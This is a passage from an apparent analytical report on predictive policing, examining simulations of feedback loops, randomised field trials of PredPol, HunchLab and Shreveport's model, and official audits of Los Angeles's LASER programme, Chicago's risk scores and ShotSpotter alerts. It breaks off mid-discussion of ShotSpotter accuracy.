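The developers' reply therefore deals with only part of the problem, because relying on victims' reports removes the feedback loop but not the bias in the reports. It is also hard to guess who loses out, since Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts and the districts with too many hot spots included middle-class and working-class ones. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults between Black people, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. Another study found that residents of Milwaukee, especially in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man.

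### Three forecasting methods in Baltimore

A police department without PredPol would probably still map recent crimes and send officers to the clusters, using the same records. The Oakland and Bogotá simulations do not show whether PredPol is worse than this older practice. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's published model with it, using real crime records from Baltimore. They represented the older practice by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each past crime and adds the bumps to make a map. One version used a month of crimes, as hot-spot policing typically does. The other used a longer history, starting with a year, to match the data that PredPol received.

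The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each morning a method allocated officers to neighbourhoods. Each crime that day had a 40 percent chance of being reported, and each officer in the neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting it, so two officers had a 75 percent chance. Reported and detected crimes went into the records for the next day's forecast. Semsar and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without public reports, and with either all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

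They defined accuracy as the share of all crimes that officers detected, and they measured fairness in several ways:

- *Between racial groups*, they compared the average share of police in mostly Black and mostly white neighbourhoods. They also compared the ratio of police share to crime share. A neighbourhood with 2 percent of the officers and 1 percent of the crime has a ratio of 2.
- *Between individual neighbourhoods*, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one has nearly everything. They applied it to police numbers and to the police-to-crime ratio.

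Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, had the smallest racial gap in police-to-crime ratio in six, and spread police most evenly between neighbourhoods in six. But its lead shrank, and by the last day the long-history map was the most accurate method in six settings. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map and in three under the long-history map.

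The racial gap grew less consistently. Under PredPol, the gap in police-to-crime ratio widened in six settings and the gap in police share in four. Where a gap narrowed, police attention had initially favoured one group of neighbourhoods and was shifting toward the other. Semsar and colleagues suggest that seasonal or other changes in reported crime can draw patrols to a new area, so that inequality falls for a while and then rises again as patrols concentrate there. The urn model, by contrast, holds crime rates constant.

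The direction of the shift also depended on which crimes were in the data. PredPol moved police toward Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, but toward white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used data on all crimes. Even then, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

This does not contradict the Oakland result, because Semsar and colleagues measured fairness against the police's own records. They treated the crimes in Baltimore's database as all the crimes that had happened, though they acknowledge that this is untrue. If police had recorded too much crime in one neighbourhood and too little in another, a forecast that reproduced the imbalance would have counted as fair. They also gave every neighbourhood the same 40 percent reporting rate, so the problem found in Bogotá could not arise in their simulation. Their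 results are better evidence about how the three methods compare than about whether any of them treats Baltimore's residents fairly.

### Feedback loops in the European simulation

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions, ran simulations to study several causes of feedback separately. The simulations in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) use artificial crimes, but some settings come from police data and victim surveys in European cities.

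One simulation had two districts with equal crime and no reports from the public. Police began with 20 percent of patrols in one district and 80 percent in the other. When patrols followed each district's share of recorded crime, the split stayed at 20 to 80, much as the urn model predicts for a department with a long history. When naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, made the forecasts, all patrols went to the district that had started with 80 percent after about 40 weeks.

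Even from an equal start, naive Bayes ended up sending every patrol to one district in all ten runs, choosing the first district in five and the second in the other five. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. FRA attributes the result to overfitting, in which a model treats chance differences in its data as real patterns. The agency had some success with regularisation, a mathematical penalty on extreme predictions.

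In another simulation, FRA used the earthquake formula on a grid of 25 cells and sent five times as many police to the highest-risk cells as to the others. Even when the starting records matched the true crime rates exactly, the program overestimated crime in those cells within a year. FRA found the same overestimation on a map of 138 Berlin subdistricts with crime rates from the city's 2019 car-theft statistics.

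The Berlin result is less realistic than it looks. The map of crime is real, but the feedback comes from FRA's assumptions that police record only a third of crimes and that a patrol makes detection five times as likely. These assumptions suit drug dealing better than car theft, which FRA itself gives as an example of a crime that victims have a reason to report, because they want to claim on their insurance.

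### From simulated patrols to real ones

The simulations differ most in where their crimes come from and whether patrols add to the records:

| Study | Crime data | Do patrols create records? | Length of run | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac, Oakland | Police drug records, checked against a health survey | Only in the second run | One year | Black people targeted at twice the white rate despite similar estimated drug use |
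| Akpinar and colleagues, Bogotá | Invented crimes, with victimisation and reporting rates from a survey | No | 189 days of forecasts | Hot spots move to districts where more victims report |
| Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore | Police records, treated as all crime | Yes | 300 days | PredPol fairer on average, but inequality between neighbourhoods grows in every setting |
| FRA, two districts | Invented crimes | Yes | 20 to 100 years | Machine learning sends all patrols to one district |
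| FRA, grid | Invented crimes, some at Berlin car-theft rates | Yes | 700 to 1,000 days | Crime in the top cells overestimated |

FRA's longest runs show where a process leads rather than what a city would experience, because a department is unlikely to keep the same software and rules for 20 years. The 300-day Baltimore simulation is closer to the length of a normal contract, but it is too short to show whether the long-history map would eventually overtake PredPol on fairness as well as accuracy. Semsar and colleagues stopped at 300 days because, over longer periods, they could not have separated the effects of feedback from changes in crime.

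In a simulation, unlike a study of real police work, researchers set the true crime rate, so they know exactly how wrong a forecast is. They can also change one condition at a time, as Akpinar and colleagues did with reporting. But the size of the effect depends on the numbers they choose. For example, two Baltimore neighbourhoods might have ten crimes each, with one officer in the first and none in the second. If each crime has a 40 percent chance of being reported and the officer has a 50 percent chance of detecting it, the records will show about seven crimes in the first neighbourhood and four in the second, counting each crime once. If the officer's chance of detecting a crime is 5 percent, the figures are 4.3 and 4, so a feedback loop has a much smaller difference to amplify. The true chance is probably far below 50 percent for most crimes, given how briefly officers stayed in flagged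 boxes in the Los Angeles trials.

As in the urn model, patrols in these simulations never deter crime, although developers argue that patrols in flagged areas prevent crime rather than generate arrests. Simulated officers also always go where the program sends them, which real officers may not do. FRA stresses that its simulations were fully automated and that people in a real police force would interpret and question the forecasts. The simulated software may also differ from the commercial product. Akpinar and colleagues could say only that, to the best of their knowledge, their model was similar to PredPol's, and FRA was unsure how closely the commercial product followed the published formula. The Markup points out that Lum and Isaac's study used none of PredPol's actual predictions.

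Lum and Isaac showed what the published algorithm would have recommended if Oakland had used it on drug crime, and their results are a good reason not to use it that way. To find out what a deployed system did, investigators need the forecasts that police received and records of where officers went.

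## Field trials in police departments

To find out whether patrols guided by forecasts prevent crime, a police department has to follow the forecasts only on randomly chosen days or in randomly chosen districts. Researchers and police ran such trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia. In Chicago, where people were not assigned at random, RAND compared people on a police list with similar people who were not on it.

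### Algorithm against analyst

The Los Angeles trial by Mohler and colleagues ran in three police divisions (Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest) between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a crime analyst and the PredPol algorithm separately mapped the boxes for the next patrols. Once both maps were ready, a random number generator picked which one officers would use for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Excluding days when the analyst was away, the trial covered 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's. Because the same officers worked the same streets under both maps, differences between neighbourhoods or between keen and reluctant officers should have evened out.

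In Southwest, the algorithm's unused maps captured 4.7 percent of crimes and the analyst's captured 2.1 percent. A companion test in Kent, England, compared forecasts on 58 days in early 2013 without giving either map to patrols. In Maidstone, the algorithm captured 9.8 percent of crimes and the analyst captured 6.8 percent. In Sevenoaks, the algorithm captured 6.8 percent and the analyst captured 4.0 percent.

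The Los Angeles analysts were a weak benchmark. They spent up to two hours a day placing boxes near recent crimes. In Southwest, a map that ranked squares by the past week's crime would have captured 2.9 percent of crimes, slightly more than the analyst did. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day, mostly studying where known offenders lived and worked.

The algorithm used a year of records, and on average 97 percent of its boxes in Southwest were in the same place the next day and 62 percent were still there a month later, compared with 27 and 3 percent of the analyst's. Much of the algorithm's advantage may therefore have come from using a longer crime history rather than from the earthquake formula. Comparing it with a simple count of each square's crimes over the past year would have tested this, but the simple maps that Mohler and colleagues scored in the trial used only three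 or seven days of crime. In the Baltimore simulation, a simple map based on a long crime history eventually became more accurate than PredPol in most settings.

### The 7.4 percent reduction

To estimate the effect on crime, Mohler and colleagues used the times at which officers logged in and out of boxes. They fitted a straight line to the daily figures:

crimes that day = μ + β × (minutes of patrol in the boxes)

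Here μ is the division's average daily crime with no patrols in the boxes, and β is the change in crime for each extra minute of patrol. On days with the algorithm's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes in the division. At the average patrol level, about 31 minutes per box per day, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of 58, or 7.4 percent. On days with the analyst's map, every 1,000 minutes was associated with 0.47 fewer crimes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

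The trial randomized which map officers used each day, but not how many minutes they spent in the boxes. Officers had more time to visit boxes on quiet days, so days with more patrol would tend to have less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. This problem affects both algorithm days and analyst days, so comparing their slopes should remove much of it. But the slopes differ by 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of 0.67, which is no evidence of a difference. Two of the trial's researchers later acknowledged this in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), writing that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

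Because each day's map was chosen at random, the published counts also allow a fair comparison of total crime under the two maps. Foothill had 346 crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 on its 117 algorithm days and 986 on its 117 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Overall, crime was about 1 percent lower on algorithm days, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The algorithm may have prevented somewhat more crime than the analysts, or no more. Since officers patrolled boxes on every day of the trial, this comparison can't show whether patrolling boxes reduces crime.

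Official summaries have confused these comparisons. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, presents the 7.4 percent as a statistically significant reduction compared with patrols based on analysts' predictions. The trial left that comparison unresolved, so a police chief who relied on the entry would be misled.

### Arrests inside the boxes

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to study whether the algorithm had changed whom police arrested. Across the three divisions, police made 5,470 arrests on analyst days and 5,325 on algorithm days, after adjusting for North Hollywood's fewer algorithm days. Inside the boxes, however, arrests nearly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days.

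The algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per 100 recorded crimes were about the same under both maps in North Hollywood and Southwest, and lower under the algorithm's map in Foothill (8.5 against 14.9). Brantingham and colleagues suggest that arrests rose because the algorithm had found places with more crime. This is plausible, but their crime counts cover 226 types of offence, not just the burglaries and car crimes that the software forecast. If officers discovered some of these offences themselves and made arrests for them, they would have added to both the arrest count and the crime count, and the ratio would hide some of the extra enforcement.

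The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. Across whole divisions, Black people accounted for 41.0 percent of arrests on analyst days and 40.6 percent on algorithm days. Each group had more than 5,000 arrests, enough to rule out a difference of much more than two percentage points. But only 6 percent of the arrests on algorithm days happened inside the boxes, so even a large shift there would barely change the division-wide percentage.

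In Southwest, Black people accounted for 71 of the 102 arrests in the analyst's boxes (70 percent) and 158 of the 208 in the algorithm's (76 percent). Chance could easily produce that gap, but with so few arrests, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. The null result therefore does not rule out a substantial increase in the Black share of arrests in the places where the software sent officers.

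Even if Black residents made up the same share of arrests under both maps, that would not show that the arrests were fair. Suppose Black residents commit 40 percent of the offences in a division but make up 60 percent of the people arrested, whichever map officers use. Comparing the maps would show no difference, although the pattern is unfair under both. The analysts and the algorithm drew on the same department's crime records, and the same officers made the arrests. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their data can't show whether arrests were already biased.

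The number of Black people arrested can also rise while their share of arrests stays the same. Police arrested 82 Black people in the analysts' boxes and 182 in the algorithm's, and people who live in a flagged area may care more about the number than the percentage. Arrests make up only about 1.6 percent of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that stops and searches rose without arrests rising too, but they had no data to check. They limit their conclusion to forecasts of reported property crime and say pessimism may be warranted if a department forecasts arrests or offences that officers choose whether to pursue.

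### Independent trials in Shreveport and Philadelphia

In Shreveport, Louisiana, the police built their own statistical model. It divided districts into squares 400 feet wide and marked those where it estimated at least a 40 percent chance of a property crime in the next month. Three districts, chosen at random from matched pairs or groups, received these maps and overtime money for patrols from June to December 2012. Three others spent overtime on places where crimes had recently clustered. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) compared property crime in each group with the same months of 2011. It fell by about 40 crimes per district with the forecasts and 24 without them. The difference of 16 crimes has a standard error of 54, so RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecasts had helped.

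The trial had little chance of detecting an effect. *Statistical power* is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent, but RAND put the power of its tests at between 10 and 30 percent. The trial could reliably have detected only a drop in crime of about 30 percent or more in the forecast districts.

Police did not follow the plan closely either. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on tactics, but the meetings never took place. One command used two-officer cars that ignored routine calls and concentrated on people with serious criminal records. The other sent out officers alone, answered calls and pursued truancy and drugs. Overtime fell from 1,316 hours in July to 410 in September, as officers fell ill, took leave or found better overtime elsewhere. During the first four months, crime in the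 more active command's two districts fell 35 percent relative to their comparison districts. RAND warns against reading much into this, because similar gaps had opened between the two groups of districts several times in the previous five years. Officers told RAND that they already knew where the hot spots were and valued the extra patrols more than the maps.

Philadelphia's police tested different ways of responding to crime forecasts. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. Azavea's HunchLab software chose three map squares per district for each eight-hour shift. In one group, officers only heard about the squares at roll call. A second group also got a marked patrol car for the squares, and a third got an unmarked car. The last group had no access to the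 software and policed as usual. The property crime phase lasted three months in summer 2015. A violent crime phase followed that winter, with the districts reassigned.

Property crime was 31 percent lower in the marked-car districts than in the control districts, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a 73 percent fall to a 78 percent rise. The other two treatment groups had slightly more property crime than the control districts. Violent crime was higher in all three treatment groups, though again not significantly. The five control districts had only 68 property crimes and 24 violent crimes in the flagged squares and their surroundings during the three-month phase, so a 31 percent reduction in property crime is about 21 crimes.

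Patrol cars in Philadelphia had no location trackers, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts and noted the officers' main activity every 15 minutes. They estimated that coverage of the flagged areas reached at least 50 percent for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. Ratcliffe and colleagues nevertheless counted crimes over the whole shift, a method called *intention to treat*. It estimates what a department would gain by adopting the policy, including the hours when cars break down or officers are busy with an arrest.

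The marked-car result also can't show how much the forecast contributed, because the Philadelphia trial had no group in which a dedicated car patrolled hot spots chosen without it. A police car that circles a few blocks all day might deter thieves even if an analyst or a sergeant had picked the blocks.

### The matched comparison in Chicago

*Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) studied the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people thought to be at the highest risk of gun violence. In this 2013 pilot, which did not use random assignment, local commanders received the names and were supposed to arrange preventive action.

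Saunders and colleagues used *propensity-score matching*, which estimates from people's records how likely each was to be on the list, then compares listed people with unlisted people who had a similar estimated chance. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to look for suspects in unsolved shootings, although its purpose was prevention.

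Matching can balance the groups only on characteristics in the records. According to CityLab's *Chicago's 'Predictive Policing' List Isn't Preventing Violence*, the list relied partly on whether someone had been arrested with a person who later became a homicide victim. If listed people faced dangers that the matching missed, they would have been shot more often than the comparison group without any intervention, and a real benefit could look like no effect. The same difference could explain some of the additional arrests, so the arrest finding justifies investigating how officers used the list but doesn't prove that they misused it.

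Saunders and colleagues also compared the city's homicide total with its past pattern and found no sign that it fell after the pilot began. But a list of 426 people could hardly have changed that total. If 1 percent of them would otherwise have been killed in a year, the list could have prevented at most about four of those deaths. The study doesn't support the claim that the list reduced violence, but it also doesn't rule out that the list saved a few people.

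### Developers and independent evaluators

The three randomised trials differ greatly in precision. In this table, the last column gives the approximate range of true effects that the data do not rule out:

| Trial | Who ran or evaluated it | What it compared | Difference in crime | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | PredPol's developers, with police | Algorithm's map and analyst's map | 1% lower | 7% lower to 5% higher |
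| Shreveport | RAND | Forecast map and recent-crime map | 4% lower | 34% lower to 25% higher |
| Philadelphia, marked cars | University researchers, with police | Forecast with a dedicated car and usual policing | 31% lower | 73% lower to 78% higher |

None of the independent trials contradicts the 7.4 percent reduction in crime that the developers reported, because none could have detected an effect that small. If crimes happen independently of one another, a trial needs about 2,700 crimes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7.4 percent reduction. At the rate in Philadelphia's control districts, recording that many would take about ten years. A trial would need about 9,000 crimes in each group, more than four times as many as in Los Angeles, to distinguish a 7.4 percent reduction from the 3.5 percent that Brantingham and colleagues report for the analysts' maps.

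The developers had a large stake in the results. Five of the seven researchers on the Los Angeles trial held PredPol stock, and the other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. Mohler and Brantingham, who had founded the company, also wrote the arrest study with one other researcher. They disclosed these interests, and their trial was larger and better controlled than the independent ones.

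The conflict of interest is easier to see in how Mohler and colleagues presented the results. They projected that Los Angeles would save $17 million a year compared with having no patrols in the boxes. By the same method, patrols using the analysts' maps would save $8 million without the software. The remaining $9 million depends on the difference between two slopes that were not distinguishable in the trial. The introduction to the 2018 paper states that algorithmic methods "double the amount of crime prevented", but a later page gives reasons why the data don't support that conclusion.

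Evaluators who are independent of the vendor can still have incentives to be optimistic. Ratcliffe and colleagues declared no financial ties to HunchLab's makers, yet in their abstract they credited marked cars with "substantial benefits" for property crime, a result that chance could easily explain. One of them was the deputy commissioner in charge of patrols in Philadelphia during the trial. Police departments may also promote a programme before anyone has evaluated it. In 2014, the Chicago commander in charge of the list told The Verge that the programme would show departments around the world how best to use predictive policing.

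Open data lets outsiders check a study's conclusions, whoever paid for the work. Hollywood (2017) deposited RAND's data for *Evaluation of the Shreveport, Louisiana Predictive Policing Programs, 2011-2012* in a research archive. PredPol did not release its predictions for independent analysis by academics or journalists, according to the technology site Gizmodo.

### Effects beyond the trial period

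None of these trials was designed to detect a runaway feedback loop. The Shreveport and Philadelphia trials assigned whole districts to different conditions, so the districts' crime records could in principle have diverged, but the trials lasted only three to seven months. In Los Angeles, the two maps alternated within the same division and drew on the same crime records, so any incident that officers discovered while following the algorithm's map could also influence the analyst's next map. A feedback loop would therefore have affected both sides of the comparison and partly cancelled out. To measure a feedback loop, a department would have to keep districts on different methods for years and check their records against a victim survey.

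Police behaviour can also change quickly during a trial, so an average over the trial period may not describe the first month or the following year. In Shreveport, effort collapsed within four months even though researchers were watching and federal money paid for the overtime. In Los Angeles, by contrast, patrol time in the boxes rose during the trial in Foothill and Southwest, and officers increasingly concentrated on a subset of the boxes.

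A department may also use the software for something the trial didn't test. Plainfield later received PredPol forecasts of violent crime, although the Los Angeles trial had covered only property crime. The product can also change hands or disappear. HunchLab's makers sold it to ShotSpotter in 2018, and by the time Ratcliffe and colleagues wrote up the Philadelphia trial, they no longer had access to the log files showing which variables had driven each forecast.

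## Official audits of programmes in use

Field trials cover a few months when researchers are watching. Much of the best evidence on the years of ordinary use that followed comes from official audits.

The Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the city's police, ordered one of these reviews in August 2018. In July, the American Civil Liberties Union and the campaign group Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had spoken at a public meeting on data-driven policing. The department suspended Operation LASER's list of "chronic offenders" as the review began. The inspector general reported in March 2019.

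### The chronic offender list in Los Angeles

The list's original points system gave a flat five points for any violent crime on record and five for any handgun arrest. In 2017 the department changed both items so that they counted repeatedly:

score = 5 × (gang member) + 5 × (on parole or probation) + 5 × (violent-crime arrests) + 5 × (gun incidents) + (quality police contacts)

The first two terms are either 1 or 0, and the other three are counts over the past two years. A gang member on parole with six police contacts and no arrests for violence scores 16. Someone whose only record is two arrests for violent crime, one involving a gun, scores 15 and ranks lower.

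The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General asked the department for every document on the programme and received two on how to choose people and follow up with them. Neither defined a violent crime, so one analyst could count only homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault while another included lesser offences. They also had no rules on whether possessing a gun counted as using one, how to establish gang membership, or what to do about arrests that prosecutors had rejected. Staff told the auditors that a "quality" contact was one where the officer's notes mentioned a gun, but that definition was not in the documents. An analyst's decision on any of these points could move a person several places on a list of twelve.

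The guidance on stopping people also said only that officers' stops should be constitutional and legal "in many situations". The auditors asked the department to change this to all situations.

The auditors then visited eight police areas that had used the programme for more than two years and found that they ran it differently:

- *Selection.* Five areas took names from informal referrals by officers. Three areas worked out the points afterwards so that they could enter these people in the database, and two did not use points at all. Three areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crime.
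- *Bulletins.* Three areas put all their listed people on one sheet, which left out details such as the arrests behind each listing. Two made no bulletins.
- *Follow-up.* Four areas sent letters to tell people they were on the list, and four did not. Two areas took no action on anyone they had listed, while another told patrol officers to try to make contact every day.

Some areas had sensible reasons for departing from the plan. For example, some stopped handing out the bulletins because residents had objected to them. But the departures meant that a person's chance of being listed, and what happened next, depended on which police station covered their street.

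The database held 637 people when the department suspended it, and 112 of them had no points. Only 255 people had a breakdown of their points by category. Of those, 44 percent had zero or one arrest for violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrest. The 2017 formula looks back only two years, so some of them may have had older violent records. Even so, these figures suggest that a programme meant to find the people most active in gun violence often listed other people.

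The database had no field for race, so the auditors looked up each active person's race. The active list was 53 percent Hispanic, 31 percent Black and 15 percent white, roughly in line with the city's arrests for violent crime over the same years (49, 34 and 12 percent). Like the arrest study from the Los Angeles trial, this comparison can't show whether the arrests were fair.

### Dosage records that counted parked cars

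Operation LASER also sent patrols to zones that analysts drew around clusters of gun crime on a heat map. Each zone was meant to stay in place for at least nine months. GPS units in patrol cars recorded the time spent in the zones, which totalled 138,498 hours across the 40 zones in 2018.

Vehicles marked "not in service" contributed 51 percent of those hours. The department said these were empty police cars parked in the zones, which it counted because even a parked car can deter crime. But the auditors found that three areas had unusually high totals, and that each included a zone around a police facility, so cars parked there had counted as patrols. One of them, Hollenbeck, reported 53,841 hours, nearly 40 percent of the city's total. The auditors estimated that vehicles parked at the three facilities may have produced up to a third of all LASER dosage.

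Excluding out-of-service vehicles, each zone received an average of 4.6 hours of police presence a day. The largest part was time at the scene of radio calls, which officers would have answered anyway. Activity that officers started themselves, such as stops and extra patrols, took up about half an hour per zone per day.

The department had two conflicting sets of records for PredPol dosage, the time officers spent in the predicted boxes. In Palantir, a data-analysis platform, officers had to enter a code when they arrived at a box and close it when they left. If they forgot to enter the code, the visit was not recorded, and if they forgot to close it, the hours kept adding up after they drove away. PredPol's own website used GPS data instead. For Devonshire in 2018, Palantir recorded 3,877 hours and PredPol recorded 901. For Harbor, Palantir had the lower figure, with 9 hours compared with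 PredPol's 373.

GPS data did not reliably show how long officers spent patrolling the boxes. The auditors downloaded records of all 24,247 PredPol visits in January 2019, which covered 1,359 boxes and totalled 1,293 hours. About 74 percent of the visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted no more than 30 seconds, so most were probably cars driving through. One box had 458 visits because it contained a police facility. GPS recorded five visits of more than ten hours each, but the officers' logs showed them answering calls elsewhere.

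A few visits wrongly recorded as long can badly distort total dosage. The 195 visits of more than an hour add up to at least 195 hours, which is more than the 17,851 visits of a minute or less, which total at most 184 hours. A commander who looked only at total dosage could mistake a few GPS errors for thousands of patrols.

The average visit in January 2019 lasted about three minutes, compared with about twenty in the trials of 2011 to 2013. Some of the gap comes from how visits were recorded, because officers in the trials logged their own while GPS picks up every passing patrol car. But the gap is still a reason not to assume that the trial results, even if sound, apply to how Los Angeles used PredPol in 2019.

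### Why the auditors could not judge effectiveness

According to Palantir, PredPol dosage rose by 41 percent from 2017 to 2018 while vehicle crime fell by 3 percent. The auditors dropped any closer analysis of this apparent success because they could not tell which dosage figures were right.

The auditors compared crime in the LASER zones after removing out-of-service hours from the zones that contained police facilities. Violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones and by 4 percent outside them. In the first quarter of 2018, dosage (the time officers spent in the zones) was 23 percent higher than a year earlier and violent crime was 2 percent lower. In the last quarter, dosage was 17 percent lower and violent crime was 9 percent lower. The zones did better than the rest of their area in seven of thirteen areas, which is about what chance would produce.

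Even accurate dosage data would not have been enough to show whether the programmes worked, because commanders often send patrols where crime is rising, and Los Angeles was running other anti-violence programmes in some of the same areas. The department had also never settled on the purpose of the person-based list. It began as a way to arrest violent people and remove them from a neighbourhood, and the department later added warning letters and offers of help. Arresting a listed person was therefore a success under the original purpose but possibly a failure under the later one.

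This weakens the strongest claim for LASER. Justice & Security Strategies, a research firm that helped design the programme, received $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in federal grants spent on it. The firm credited LASER with reducing homicides in the Newton area by 56 percent, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance alone, but anything else that changed in Newton that year could have caused it. The result is also weak evidence about areas that joined later and ran the programme their own way. Even Newton had drifted from the design by the time of the audit. It gave the auditors only four bulletins and said its officers had never received any of them.

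The same gaps make claims of harm hard to support. The auditors read 2,250 entries about listed people and concluded that the programme's direct effect on most of them was "somewhat limited". Almost 30 percent of the people had no entries, and officers usually failed to find the people they looked for. The auditors found one misconduct complaint that seemed to arise from a person's place on the list, and one use of force connected to the programme.

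Given these numbers, constant harassment of everyone listed is unlikely, but the programme may still have done harm. For about half of the entries, including most arrests and stops, the auditors could not tell whether officers had acted because of the list. Half of the areas visited sent no letters telling people they were listed, and people who don't know they are listed can't complain about it. The burden was also uneven. About 8 percent of listed people had more than ten entries, and one area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person shown or to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

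Short police visits to PredPol's boxes weaken both the claim that the programme led to wrongful stops and the claim that it deterred crime. A car that passes through a box in 20 seconds is unlikely to lead to a wrongful stop or deter many thieves. The longer visits matter more for both questions, but the data did not link them to what officers did there.

### Risk scores in Chicago

Chicago spent $3.8 million in federal grants on its Strategic Subject List and its successor, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. The list grew from 426 names in the 2013 pilot to 399,412 people with a score by July 2018. The successor replaced numerical scores with risk tiers and no longer used gang affiliation or drug arrests. It covered 313,513 people in March 2019.

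Under both models, only people with a recent arrest got a score. Police gave an identification number to each person they arrested and fingerprinted, but not to victims. Someone arrested for a minor, non-violent offence therefore got a score, while a person who had been shot but never arrested did not. This was a serious gap in a programme that was supposed to help likely victims.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General called the scores unreliable, meaning that they were a poor basis for police work. It did not test them against later shootings. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Each score was a forecast for the next eighteen months, so all of them had expired by early 2018, but officers could still see them for almost a year after that. Anyone first arrested during the period without updates had no score, and people who had stayed out of trouble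 kept their old scores.

The records behind the scores also contained errors. Some lacked the person's age at latest arrest, which strongly affected the score. Others listed crimes committed after the person's recorded date of death, or more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. The auditors found that such errors affected only a small percentage of people, so the outdated scores were probably the bigger problem.

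Officers often misunderstood what a score meant. The department had written training material only for the third version of the model, and two commanders told the auditors they knew of no formal training. One commander estimated that about 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were gang members. The department's own data listed 16.3 percent of people with a score as confirmed members. An officer who shared these beliefs would have treated the score as a gang label and been wrong about most people who had one.

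Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and no supervisor monitored how officers used them. From March 2015 officers also noted scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. Senior police staff told the auditors that no outside agency had access, but the department had signed an agreement in July 2015 to share scores with the county sheriff. The department also sent some scores to prosecutors and told the mayor's office whether people involved in shootings had a score. Staff at the outside agencies said they had received no guidance on how to use the scores.

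The auditors' most serious concern was about arrests that never led to a conviction. Several of the models' variables counted arrests, whether the case was later proven or dismissed. Suppose police arrest a man for carrying a gun and a judge throws out the charge. The arrest still raises his score, which could help put him on the list for a "custom notification", a visit meant to connect people at risk with social services. If police arrested him again, he could face harsher charges under the department's rules because he had received the visit.

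One reasonable argument for counting arrests is that trials take months or years, so a model that used only cases with verdicts would miss people who are in danger now. Another is that an arrest might predict that someone will be shot, whether or not they were guilty. The auditors took no position on whether arrests predict violence. They recommended that models treat arrests with and without convictions differently, and that the police take particular care wherever a score can have negative consequences. Whether an arrest led to a conviction would matter much less if a score led only to an offer of help.

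RAND evaluated the first version of the model, but the department was using the fifth by the time RAND published the results. Neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions two to five.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Gunshot detection looks easier to audit than crime forecasting, because each alert gives police a time and place to check for evidence. A ShotSpotter employee also listens to each recording before the company alerts the police. Chicago agreed to pay the company $33 million over three years to cover twelve police districts.

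Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined the 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. In 4,556 cases, officers recorded a crime that probably involved a gun. The summary gives this as 9.1 percent but sets the figure beside the 41,830 alerts that had a recorded outcome, and 4,556 is 10.9 percent of those. The difference depends on what one assumes about the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome:

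| Assumption about the missing outcomes | Calculation | Share with evidence of gun crime |
|---|---|---|
| Police found nothing in any of them | 4,556 ÷ 50,176 | 9.1% |
| They resemble the other alerts | 4,556 ÷ 41,830 | 10.9% |
| Police found evidence in all of them | 12,902 ÷ 50,176 | 25.7% |

The last assumption is implausible, but it shows how much the missing records could change the estimate. The most likely explanation may be that officers reported the result only once when several alerts concerned the same incident. Dispatchers had marked 8,379 alerts as duplicates, which is close to the number of missing outcomes, and the auditors kept these alerts in the count. If many of the missing outcomes belong to duplicates, 10.9 percent is the better estimate of how often a separate incident produced evidence. For measuring the police time spent, the right denominator is the number of times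 officers went out.

Neither percentage shows how often ShotSpotter was right. For that, one also needs to know how often police find evidence when a shooting really has happened:

share of alerts with evidence = share that are real gunfire × chance of finding evidence of real gunfire

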